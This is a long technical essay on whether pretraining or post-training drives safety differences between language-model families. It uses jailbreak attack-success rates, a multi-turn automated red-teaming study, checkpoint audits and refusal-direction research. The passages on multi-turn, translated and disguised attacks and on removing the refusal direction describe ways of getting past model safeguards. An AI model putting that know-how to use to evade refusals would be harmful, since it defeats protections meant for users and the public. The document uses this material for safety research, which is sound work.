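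In the first invented table, the mean ASR is 28.75% and the variance is 279.7. With two bases and two recipes, the variance divides exactly:

recipe: (32.5 / 2)² = 264.1, or 94%

base: (7.5 / 2)² = 14.1, or 5%

interaction: (5 / 4)² = 1.6, or 1%

The recipe accounted for 81% of the gap but accounts for 94% of the variance, because squaring exaggerates the larger effect.

A variance share also depends on how different the tested recipes and bases were. Suppose that the investigator had tested recipe C instead of recipe B, and that C is much like A:

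| | Recipe A | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10% | 15% |
| Base B | 15% | 20% |

The choice of base model now accounts for 50% of the variance instead of 5%. The base models haven't changed, and switching between them under recipe A still adds 5 points. Its share rose because the recipes became more alike.

For this reason Lewontin called the analysis of variance "local". He was writing about genes and environments, mainly to argue that a highly heritable trait isn't necessarily hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely when the environment does. Similarly, if every developer used the same safety recipe, base models and chance would account for all the variance in ASR, but a better recipe might still make every model safe. So even if pretraining accounts for a large share of a gap, post-training may still be able to close it.

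*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in its models' average vulnerability to the pretraining data recipe. All the models in that comparison had the same post-training recipe, so the figure cannot show whether pretraining data matters more than post-training.

Claims about which factor has the larger effect can have a similar weakness. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often models soften their claims when replying to one another. One version of Llama did so in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself and 16% of its replies to a version with a different recipe. That difference was larger than any they found between four families. But one of the Llama recipes trained the model on DeepSeek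 R1's reasoning, while the four families were represented only by ordinary assistants, so the recipes may simply have varied more than the families.

Removing one source of variation also does not always bring models closer together. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, Llama's ASR was 3.6 points higher than Gemma 2 9B's when both were trained with SFT, and 18.4 points higher when both were trained with ORPO. Standardizing the recipe could therefore narrow or widen the gap between base models, depending on the recipe.

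### What else differs between base models

To attribute the base effect to pretraining data, an investigator has to rule out at least four other differences.

**Architecture.** Most language models are transformers, but developers vary the design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a near-copy of Olmo 3 7B in which recurrent layers replaced three quarters of the attention layers. They used the same pretraining data and nearly the same SFT and DPO data. After DPO, the hybrid scored 13.0 points higher than Olmo 3 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, and 12.0 points lower on BBH, a test of reasoning.

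Architecture may therefore change what a model learns from a given recipe, but the comparison does not fully isolate its effect. Merrill and colleagues also changed some training settings, and the hybrid's scores varied with the software used to run it. They did not test safety, so we don't know whether architecture affects refusal in this pair. Both models are public, so this would be fairly easy to test.

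The tokenizer divides text into tokens, and each model family generally has its own. It could affect how a model handles requests with unusual spelling or in other languages. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, data, training budget and starting parameters, to study robustness to altered text in five languages. Giving these models the same safety training could show how much the tokenizer affects refusal.

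Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Olmo 3 7B, according to Merrill and colleagues. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can change how a model responds to later training. They gave the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from one pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. After tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion.

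Checkpoints from one run also differ in their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained separate, much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. The same fine-tuning did more damage to the models with longer pretraining. They measured general ability, not refusal, and saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter Olmo models up to 3 trillion tokens. Still, the finding is a good reason to match token counts before blaming the content of a corpus.

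In distillation, a developer trains a model to match the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Google made Gemma 2 9B this way, unlike the Llama and Qwen models in their study, and suspect that this explains some of its unusual internal behaviour. Gemma's base model may have inherited something from its teacher that was never in its own corpus. Testing this would require two pretraining runs on the same text, one with the teacher and one without. When another model writes the post-training answers, as DeepSeek R1 did for Olmo 3, that model's influence is part of the post-training recipe and moves with it when recipes are swapped.

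Some designs keep all four fixed. Lu and colleagues trained their versions from a single checkpoint for the same number of further tokens, so the versions shared an architecture, a tokenizer, a token count and almost all of their training history. Such a design can test only the last part of pretraining. Training complete models from scratch on different corpora removes that limit, but is currently affordable mainly for small models.

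Post-training recipes also combine several components, but testing these separately costs less than it does for pretraining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares two models with the same architecture, pretraining corpus and general post-training. One learned to refuse, while the other learned to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The paper also compares o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two OpenAI products that used these respective approaches but differ in many other ways. Both comparisons showed similar patterns, which makes it more likely that safety training contributed to the difference between the products, but only the controlled comparison can show how large its effect was.

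### Choosing a design

Cross-tuning, which applies each model family's post-training recipe to the other's base model, fills in the whole two-by-two table of base models and recipes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) introduced the method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find the source of cognitive biases. It does not separate a base model's pretraining data from its other features, so isolating the effect of the data also requires other designs. Comparing released checkpoints takes much less compute but shows less. For example, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that Olmo 3's branches differ in both data and training objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

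| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare released families | Everything about the models | Test conditions | The size of the gap |
| Compare checkpoints of one model (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*) | Training stage | Pretraining run, architecture, tokenizer | The total change over each stage in that model |
| Change only the safety training (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*) | Safety method | Architecture, pretraining corpus, other post-training | The effect of the method on that kind of base |
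| Cross-tuning (Itzhak and colleagues) | Base model and post-training data | Fine-tuning method | The effect of each and their interaction, with the base as a package |
| Branch from one checkpoint (Lu and colleagues) | Last part of the pretraining data | Earlier pretraining, architecture, tokenizer, token count, post-training | The effect of late pretraining data |
| Repeat pretraining on several corpora (Chang and colleagues) | Data recipe and random seeds | Architecture, token count, post-training recipe | The effects of data and chance under one recipe |
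| Change the architecture (Merrill and colleagues) | Layer type and a few settings | Nearly all training data | Approximately, the effect of architecture |
| Change the tokenizer (Altıntaş and colleagues) | Tokenizer | Architecture, data, budget, starting parameters | The effect of the tokenizer |
| Change the length of pretraining (Springer and colleagues) | Token count | Architecture, data source, fine-tuning | The effect of longer pretraining |
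| Cross several corpora with several recipes, repeating every run | Data recipe, post-training recipe and seeds | Architecture, tokenizer, token count | The effects of data and recipe, their interaction, and chance |

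## What developers disclose and what it can show

All of these experiments take compute. Before choosing one, an investigator can read what the developers have published about their training, which takes little effort and may rule out some explanations. The amount published varies widely between model families.

### What the developers published

Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family released in July 2026, is among the best documented. Xu, Turki and colleagues released the data and the weights, with a checkpoint for each main stage of post-training (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). For pretraining, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the large datasets and describes a classifier that removes toxic documents, though it doesn't give the number removed.

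According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text conversations in the SFT data are refusal-style safety examples. The 8-billion-parameter model then goes through an extra stage based on the Apertus Charter, a public statement of the principles the model should follow. The model answers 8,354 prompts from an English safety dataset, and a Qwen model judges each answer against the charter and gives feedback. The 70-billion-parameter model skips this stage because the stage lowered its scores in trials, mainly in mathematics. The developers later traced the drop to an inconsistent tokenizer configuration. The difference in safety training between the two sizes is therefore partly accidental.

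Google published much less about Gemma 4, released in April 2026. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has one sentence on filtering the pretraining data, which was done partly "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, adds that Google filtered out child sexual abuse material at several points. Neither document gives the amount of data removed.

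The table compares these two families with Olmo 3, using the figures for Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

| | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of harmful text in pretraining | Classifier for toxic documents | "Unsafe utterances", no method or amount | Filter for adult sites |
| Safety data in SFT | About 16,000 of 3.7 million (0.4%) | No amount | 110,295 of 2.15 million (5.1%) |
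| Preference or RL training for safety | 8,354 charter prompts, 8B model only | Unspecified "train-time mitigations" | 26,671 of 259,922 DPO prompts (10.3%); no safety category in RL |
| Safety tests | HarmBench, a bias test, over-refusal, manual tests in five languages | "Minimal policy violations", no rates | Rates on several benchmarks |
| Public training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public checkpoints | Base model and post-training stages | Base and final models | All stages |

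*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of several other families. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the most popular 2025 language model from each of the ten most-downloaded developers for five kinds of safeguard. Six of the ten models had at least a brief description of selecting training data for safety. GPT-OSS had a paragraph and Qwen3 had one to three sentences, while DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 had nothing. Some of the longer descriptions were about safety fine-tuning, so they reveal little about the pretraining corpus.

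None of the ten developers described training designed to make a model resist later tampering. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model for harmful purposes as a test before release. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* notes that OpenAI also published results from its own jailbreak tests, in which GPT-OSS 20B scored between 0.960 and 0.982 for refusal.

For Llama 3.3, the same Cisco study quotes Meta as putting developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". This describes who should be responsible for safety but doesn't explain how Meta trained the model.

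The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade these summaries. In the grades listed in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, Apertus 1.5 received an A+ for usefulness, Gemma 4 a C and DeepSeek-V4 a D+. The lab could not find a summary for GPT-OSS.

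Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes safety filtering only in general terms: the process "may also involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content". AI Accountability Lab's evaluation, *Gemma 4* (2026), found that this summary was almost the same as the one for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro models, so it would be little help in explaining a difference between Gemma and Gemini.

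Even a perfect summary would leave out much of what an investigator needs. The EU template covers data sources, copyright and the removal of illegal content, but has no section on safety training.

### Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 compared

Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B are close in size. In Neuwinger and colleagues' HarmBench tests, Olmo was safer in English, while Gemma was safer when the prompts were translated.

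One possible explanation is that Olmo's refusal examples are nearly all in English. An investigator can check this by downloading the SFT data, selecting the examples with a safety label and counting how many are in each language. If many refusals are in other languages, this explanation becomes much less likely. Google reports that Gemma 4's pretraining data covers more than 140 languages, but does not say which languages the safety examples are in. The investigator could learn the languages of Olmo's safety examples, but not whether Gemma's were different.

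Training on refusals before post-training can also affect a model's safety behavior. An investigator can search the Tülu 3 text in Olmo 3's midtraining data for refusals and, if there are many, avoid attributing their effect to ordinary web pages. Google has not published the equivalent data for Gemma, so if a Gemma base model were unusually cautious, an investigator could not check whether the cause was filtered web text or refusals added late in pretraining.

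Olmo's developers also disclosed that DeepSeek R1 wrote some of the refusals. Google's EU summary lists the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data but doesn't specify which parts of training used that data.

General statements are also easy to misread. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions adding refusals to the post-training data to reduce hallucinations. These teach the model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, which is different from declining a harmful request. Google also removed unsafe answers from that data, which prevents the model from imitating them but doesn't show it how to refuse.

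The safety results have a similar problem. "Minimal policy violations" could mean one failure in a thousand prompts or one in twenty, and the difficulty of the prompts is unknown. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 12.3% for Gemma 4 under automated attacks, and 52.8% for misinformation. Google may well have found few violations in its own tests, but an investigator can't use that result to predict how the model will do in other tests.

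The same study found an ASR of 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 33.7% for Gemma 3, followed by a 21-point drop for Gemma 4. The researchers ran the attack search only three times per model, but the rise and the fall appeared in every run. They suspect that adding image input weakened Gemma 3's safety training, though Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest ASR of the three. Google describes Gemma 4's pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the new thinking mode as a significant difference. These published descriptions don't explain why the ASR fell.

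Olmo's documentation has gaps too. It has no safety category for pretraining, so nobody can look up how much harmful text the corpus contains. But Ettinger and colleagues released a sample of 150 billion tokens, and an investigator can estimate the amount by running a classifier over it.

Even knowing how much safety data each developer used is not enough to identify the cause of a safety difference. The share of safety examples in Olmo 3's SFT data is about twelve times that in Apertus 1.5's. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 32B had a lower ASR than Apertus v1.5 8B on jailbreaks, as expected if more safety data makes a model safer, but a much higher ASR on translated requests. Either result could also reflect the models' differences in size, pretraining or languages, and their developers may have counted different things as safety data.

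### Cisco's explanation of its results

Many commentators attribute safety differences to the developers' priorities. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* is a good test of this reasoning because Cisco's researchers measured eight models and then used the developers' own documents to interpret the results.

They first sent each model 1,024 separate harmful prompts. For the multi-turn tests, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker, with 96 harmful aims and five strategies. It adapted its messages to the model's replies, usually over 5 to 10 turns, and also judged whether it had succeeded. The table gives the two attack success rates (ASRs) and, where Casper and colleagues covered the same family, how much that family's documentation contained about selecting data for safety.

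| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points | Text on selecting data for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 70.8 | not covered |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 70.3 | not covered |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 73.5 | 1–3 sentences |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 61.6 | not covered |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 47.9 | a paragraph |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 40.9 | none |
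| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.4% | 39.7% | 33.3 | a paragraph |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 10.5 | 1–3 sentences |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.1% with single prompts to 64.2% in conversations. Single-turn tests miss much of the difference between these models. Qwen3 did slightly better than Gemma 3 on single prompts but 60 points worse in conversations.

Cisco's researchers infer that the increases reflect each company's approach to alignment. In their view, Meta and Alibaba focused on capabilities and left developers to add safeguards, while Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety. They cite Meta's "driver seat" remark and Google's reference to "rigorous safety protocols". The inference is plausible, since a company that cares more about safety will probably do more safety training, but the study provides little evidence for it.

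How much a company publishes about safety may not match how much it trains for it. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are in the same category in Casper and colleagues' count, yet they were 60 points apart in conversations. GLM-4.5-Air did better than Phi-4, even though Phi-4 had a paragraph on selecting data for safety and GLM-4.5-Air's family had no text on it. Casper and colleagues warn that their table isn't a scorecard and that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it.

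Readers can also disagree about what a document contains. Cisco lists Alibaba among the companies whose technical reports did not acknowledge safety or security, but Casper and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 report has one to three sentences on selecting data for safety. Cisco counts Meta among the companies that described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, but the attack success rate for Llama in conversations was within a percentage point of the rate for Qwen.

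A more serious problem with the contrast between Llama and Gemma is that the Llama model has 70 billion parameters and the Gemma model has 1 billion. A very small model might lose track of a long conversation, or give answers too poor for the judge to count as harmful, and either would lower its ASR. The single-turn results are consistent with this. Gemma's ASR was 15.3% and Llama's was 16.7%, so Google's supposed emphasis on safety made little apparent difference when the model received only one message.

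Size might not be the explanation either. In the Huawei study of 32 models, the larger of two Gemma 3 models was safer, although that study did not include multi-turn attacks. Running Cisco's tests on a larger Gemma 3 model would help settle the question, and Cisco lists comparisons of different sizes within a family as future work.

Cisco also didn't vary any part of the training. The eight models come from eight developers and differ in their corpora, architectures, post-training recipes and release dates, so many explanations fit the results. The changes between Gemma generations also give reason to doubt that a company's general priorities determine its models' safety, because Google's priorities would have had to weaken after Gemma 2 and recover before Gemma 4.

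Even if Cisco is right that Google prioritized safety, that wouldn't establish how much of the gap comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. A company that cares about safety could filter its corpus more strictly, add more refusals to its SFT data, or do both.

### Using disclosures to plan experiments

Disclosures are more useful for deciding what to test. They can rule out an explanation when a developer publishes the data or states that a stage did not happen. For example, the charter stage cannot explain any of Apertus 1.5 70B's behavior, because the model skipped it. But an omission doesn't rule out an explanation. DeepSeek's report on R1 doesn't mention filtering, and an investigator shouldn't conclude from this that DeepSeek did none.

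Public data also allows direct checks for contamination. An investigator can search Olmo 3's training corpus for HarmBench prompts, but for Qwen3 must rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model does worse on reworded prompts.

Release notes help to identify models with a common base. Ettinger and colleagues released the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which they trained from the base model with RL, without SFT or DPO. The 7-billion-parameter versions share their pretraining with Olmo 3 7B Instruct but were not trained on its safety examples. Comparing them with Instruct would show how a model given the full post-training recipe differs from one given only RL on tasks such as mathematics or code.

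In other cases, investigators can't run the experiment they want. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3 32B has no released base model, so an outsider can't apply a different post-training recipe to it from the start. When Nguyen and colleagues trained base models to refuse, the Qwen3 model they used was the 8-billion-parameter one.

Published training costs can also help decide which explanations to test first. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining and its later phases took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Repeating the post-training is much cheaper, so it makes sense to start with explanations that involve only post-training, unless there is a strong reason to suspect the corpus.

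Casper and colleagues call for developers to report openly how they manage risks, using standardized documentation. They note that model cards often omit how much data a filter removed and how much compute it used, which makes filtering studies hard to compare. For post-training, it would help to know the number and languages of the safety examples and who wrote the answers. Developers could publish these details without releasing the data.

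For Apertus, such details point to an experiment that requires little compute. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, version 1.5 of the 8-billion-parameter model complied with fewer plain harmful requests than the original version, but also refused more harmless ones. Version 1.5 had 4 trillion tokens of additional pretraining and new post-training, including the charter stage with its English safety prompts. The charter stage is an obvious possible cause of both changes. Xu and colleagues released the checkpoints from immediately before and after it, so an investigator could test this explanation by running the same prompts on both, without training anything.

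## Comparing a base model with its later checkpoints

Testing a model's released checkpoints in order shows at which stage it began to refuse harmful requests. This requires no training, only a copy of the model from each stage. The base model is the hardest checkpoint to test. Its developers have not yet trained it to answer requests, so its measured safety depends heavily on how the tester presents the requests.

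### How to question a base model

Testers usually choose one of three prompt formats. In a plain completion, they give the model only the request, such as the question about cutting down a stop sign, and let it continue the text. A chat template, or a simpler version with labels such as "User" and "Assistant", presents the request as a turn in a conversation. A few-shot prompt puts several answered questions before the request so the model can copy the pattern.

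In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) needed a different prompt format for each of three base models. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its family's chat template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until they altered the template slightly. For LLaMA 1 7B, they used plain labels and left out the system prompt of Vicuna, an assistant built from LLaMA 1, because that prompt might have shown the base model how to behave like an assistant.

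A system prompt can greatly change the result. A follow-up comment on the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when prompted with plain labels. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. Some of these refusals were "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have refused all of those too.

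Another commenter suggested that labels matter because a base model predicts how a character would reply, and a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples than an "assistant". A refusal after the label "Assistant" therefore shows only that the model predicts assistants will refuse, not that it tends to avoid harmful text in general.

Few-shot prompts work well when the tester only needs answers in a fixed form. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used four examples to get base models to label statements as true or false. Examples are a problem in tests of refusal, because examples of helpful answers encourage the model to comply, and examples of refusals demonstrate the behaviour that the test should measure.

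Testers should therefore run a base model in several formats and report the range. They should also test the later checkpoints in the same formats, because otherwise the format and the training change at the same step. Each response needs one of three labels: refusal, harmful answer or neither.

### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* covers twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of Instruct and Think, and the five RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RL. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab gave each checkpoint 436 plain requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a benchmark with twelve hazard categories. They took one answer to each request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. They also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, a version of Mistral 7B that decides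 whether a response fulfils the request.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
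| Think after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero Math | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero General | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement appears at the SFT stage. On SORRY-Bench, the number of unsafe answers fell from 170 for the base model to 13 for Instruct after SFT, a drop of 36 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the change of format, because the base model received a plain completion prompt and the later checkpoints received their chat templates.

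DPO made both branches less safe on both benchmarks. The SORRY-Bench result alone would be weak evidence, because the increase for Instruct was only 10 unsafe answers. When the researchers reran the same SFT checkpoint with the same settings, it gave 17 unsafe answers instead of 13. On AILuminate the increase was about 49 unsafe answers, which is too large to be explained by that kind of variation.

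The increase is surprising because Instruct's DPO data included safety prompts. It may have happened because many pairs favoured a large Qwen model's answer over a very small one's, which would teach Olmo to give fuller answers even to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues also saw refusal rates fall after DPO in their small Olmo models, so this may be a common side effect.

RL had a mixed effect. It made Think safer on both benchmarks, but Instruct became safer on SORRY-Bench and slightly less safe on AILuminate.

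The measured drop in Instruct's safety after SFT depends on the judge. With Claude as the judge, Instruct's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose by less than a point from the SFT checkpoint to the final one. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the share of requests Instruct fulfilled rose by 10 points. With either judge, the base model was much less safe than any Instruct checkpoint, and the SFT checkpoint was the safest.

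### Instruct and Think

The final Think model gave unsafe answers more often than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). The gap was about 30 points in Ettinger and colleagues' tests with disguised prompts, which this audit did not include.

Differences in safety data may not be the cause, because Think also reasons before it answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that turning on thinking in Qwen3 models, with no change in training, raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, could be due to chance. Increases of this size could explain the whole gap between Instruct and Think on plain requests, but probably not the 30-point gap on disguised ones.

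The Think and Instruct branches also separate later than their names suggest, because Instruct's first round of SFT was on reasoning too. If Instruct's second round started from the Think SFT checkpoint, training on direct answers lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.9% to 3.0%.

### What a drop between stages measures

Parts of post-training other than safety examples also change the unsafe rate. The RL-Zero models were trained on none of the safety examples in SFT and DPO, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%. They share a base model and all received chat templates, so neither can explain the spread.

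RL on precise instruction following gave the lowest rate of the five. The resulting model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the finished Instruct model, as scored by SORRY-Bench's judge. Reading a sample of its answers would show whether it had learned to refuse more often or had produced text that met some formal requirement without giving useful help.

RL-Zero General fulfilled 89.0% of the requests, compared with 55.4% for the base model. This suggests that the base model is a poor stand-in for an assistant without safety training. Post-training makes a model more dangerous by teaching it to answer requests, and safer by teaching it to refuse some of them. The drop from base to Instruct, 31 points according to SORRY-Bench's judge, shows only the net effect. The drop from RL-Zero General to Instruct is 65 points.

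The drop in unsafe answers after post-training is harder to interpret when the base model is weak. Suppose one base model rambles and gives unsafe answers to 15% of requests, while a more fluent one gives them to 60%. If both end at 4% after the same post-training, the drops are 11 and 56 percentage points, although both models learned to refuse equally well.

The drop also applies to only one base model. In the notation used earlier for a base model and a recipe, with Claude's figures for SORRY-Bench:

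drop = y(Olmo base, no recipe) − y(Olmo base, Olmo recipe) = 39.0 − 3.9 = 35.1 points

To explain a gap between Olmo and another family, an investigator also needs y(other base, Olmo recipe), the rate for the other family's base model after Olmo's recipe. The Olmo checkpoints can't provide this. If the other base model started at 20%, the recipe could not lower its rate by 35 points. The recipe might also work less well on that model, as Nguyen and colleagues' SFT worked less well on Llama than on Qwen.

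A set of checkpoints is better suited to comparing post-training recipes applied to the same base model, such as those for Instruct and Think. Other released models that share a base allow the same comparison.

### Refusals before post-training

Some of an assistant's safety may already come from its base model. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the matching assistants, and counted the responses that began with stock phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% on average and the assistants 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to something about the harmful ones, not just failing to answer.

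The exact rates mean little, because small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's behaviour and because counting phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. But according to the post, earlier work also found refusals in two base models beyond these three, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

These refusals could have come from conversations with other assistants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted many of its replies online, so a corpus collected later probably contains some of its refusals. LLaMA 1 is a useful test because Meta collected its web text before the release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts.

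LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were often short and blunt, or claimed that the model was unable to help, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read much more like an assistant's. Transcripts in the newer corpora could explain this difference, but so could LLaMA 1's weaker general ability.

Ordinary human writing is another likely source of refusals. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is that people on the internet very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. This would fit LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals, but it doesn't explain as well why a model would refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

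Developers may also have put assistant data into pretraining themselves. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's developers mixed instruction data into its pretraining corpus and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. They suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text, which could make refusals a larger share of the remaining responses to harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation of their study, since it makes a base model harder to distinguish from an assistant.

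### Instruction data inside the Olmo 3 base model

Ettinger and colleagues report that they deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. They also judged candidate data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. The final phase of base training, which extends the model to long documents, includes more of the midtraining data. "Olmo 3 Base" is the model after all these phases, so its unsafe rate of 39.0% does not describe a model trained only on web pages, papers and code.

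The Tülu 3 text makes up about 1.1% of midtraining, and only part of it concerns safety. But even a small amount could matter, because it comes late in training and has the same format as the test, a request followed by an assistant's reply.

To test whether midtraining taught the model to refuse harmful requests, an investigator could give the same harmful and harmless prompts to the checkpoints from before and after midtraining. If refusals of harmful requests rose sharply, midtraining would be the likely source. If they were already common before midtraining, the investigator should look for the source in the main pretraining corpus.

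A rise would not prove that the Tülu text caused it, because the other 99% of the mixture is also new and the model becomes better at answering in general. A search of the Tülu text for refusals could start with the team's 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining data. If the sample has the same proportions as the full mixture, it contains about 110 million tokens of Tülu text.

If a base model refuses because its developer added assistant conversations in midtraining, an investigator who compares base models across families will attribute the effect to pretraining, even though the data resemble post-training data. Reporting midtraining separately is clearer wherever the checkpoints exist. Studies that deliberately add safety text to pretraining can then show how much effect such data has.

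### Does the refusal direction exist before post-training?

Researchers have also looked for the origin of refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then took the difference:

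refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

In 13 open assistants, removing this direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A single direction therefore controls much of an assistant's refusal behaviour. The question is whether post-training creates this direction or whether it was already in the base model.

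Four studies seem to give conflicting answers, but they used different tests.

| Study | Base models | Source of the direction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Four models | The assistant | Compare it with the base model's activations | Similar for harmful requests, much less so for harmless ones |
| Kissane and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B | Both base model and assistant | Add it to or remove it from the base model | Adding it caused refusals in all three; removing it stopped them in Qwen and Gemma |
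| Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and others | Each model separately | Compare directions, and use the base model's on later models | Low similarity, and mostly poor transfer |
| Labunets | OLMo 2 1B | Each checkpoint separately | Remove it from the same checkpoint | Almost no effect in the base model, a clear effect from SFT onwards |

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction already exists in base models and that safety training repurposes it. But they only measured similarity. Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject and wording, so the base model's activations could reflect harmful topics in a way that doesn't affect what it writes. They also stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which the later results contradict.

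Kissane and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the activations and observed the responses. Adding the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it made Qwen and Gemma almost stop refusing. Removing the direction did not work in LLaMA 1, so post-training may have changed the mechanism more in that family. LLaMA 1's corpus is also the least likely of the three to contain assistant conversations. The early refusal direction in Qwen and Gemma could therefore come from assistant data in pretraining, although three models are too few to establish this.

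Du and colleagues calculated a separate refusal direction for each model. The Llama 3.1 8B base model's direction had little similarity to those of two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and an SFT model trained on Tülu 3 data. Removing the base model's direction from Instruct lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing Instruct's own direction lowered them to 1%. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

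Their results for the SFT model are less clear. Removing the base model's direction had no effect on the SFT model's refusals, but removing the SFT model's own direction only lowered them from 99% to 79%, so removal was a weak test. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so that direction can clearly cause refusals in at least one later model.

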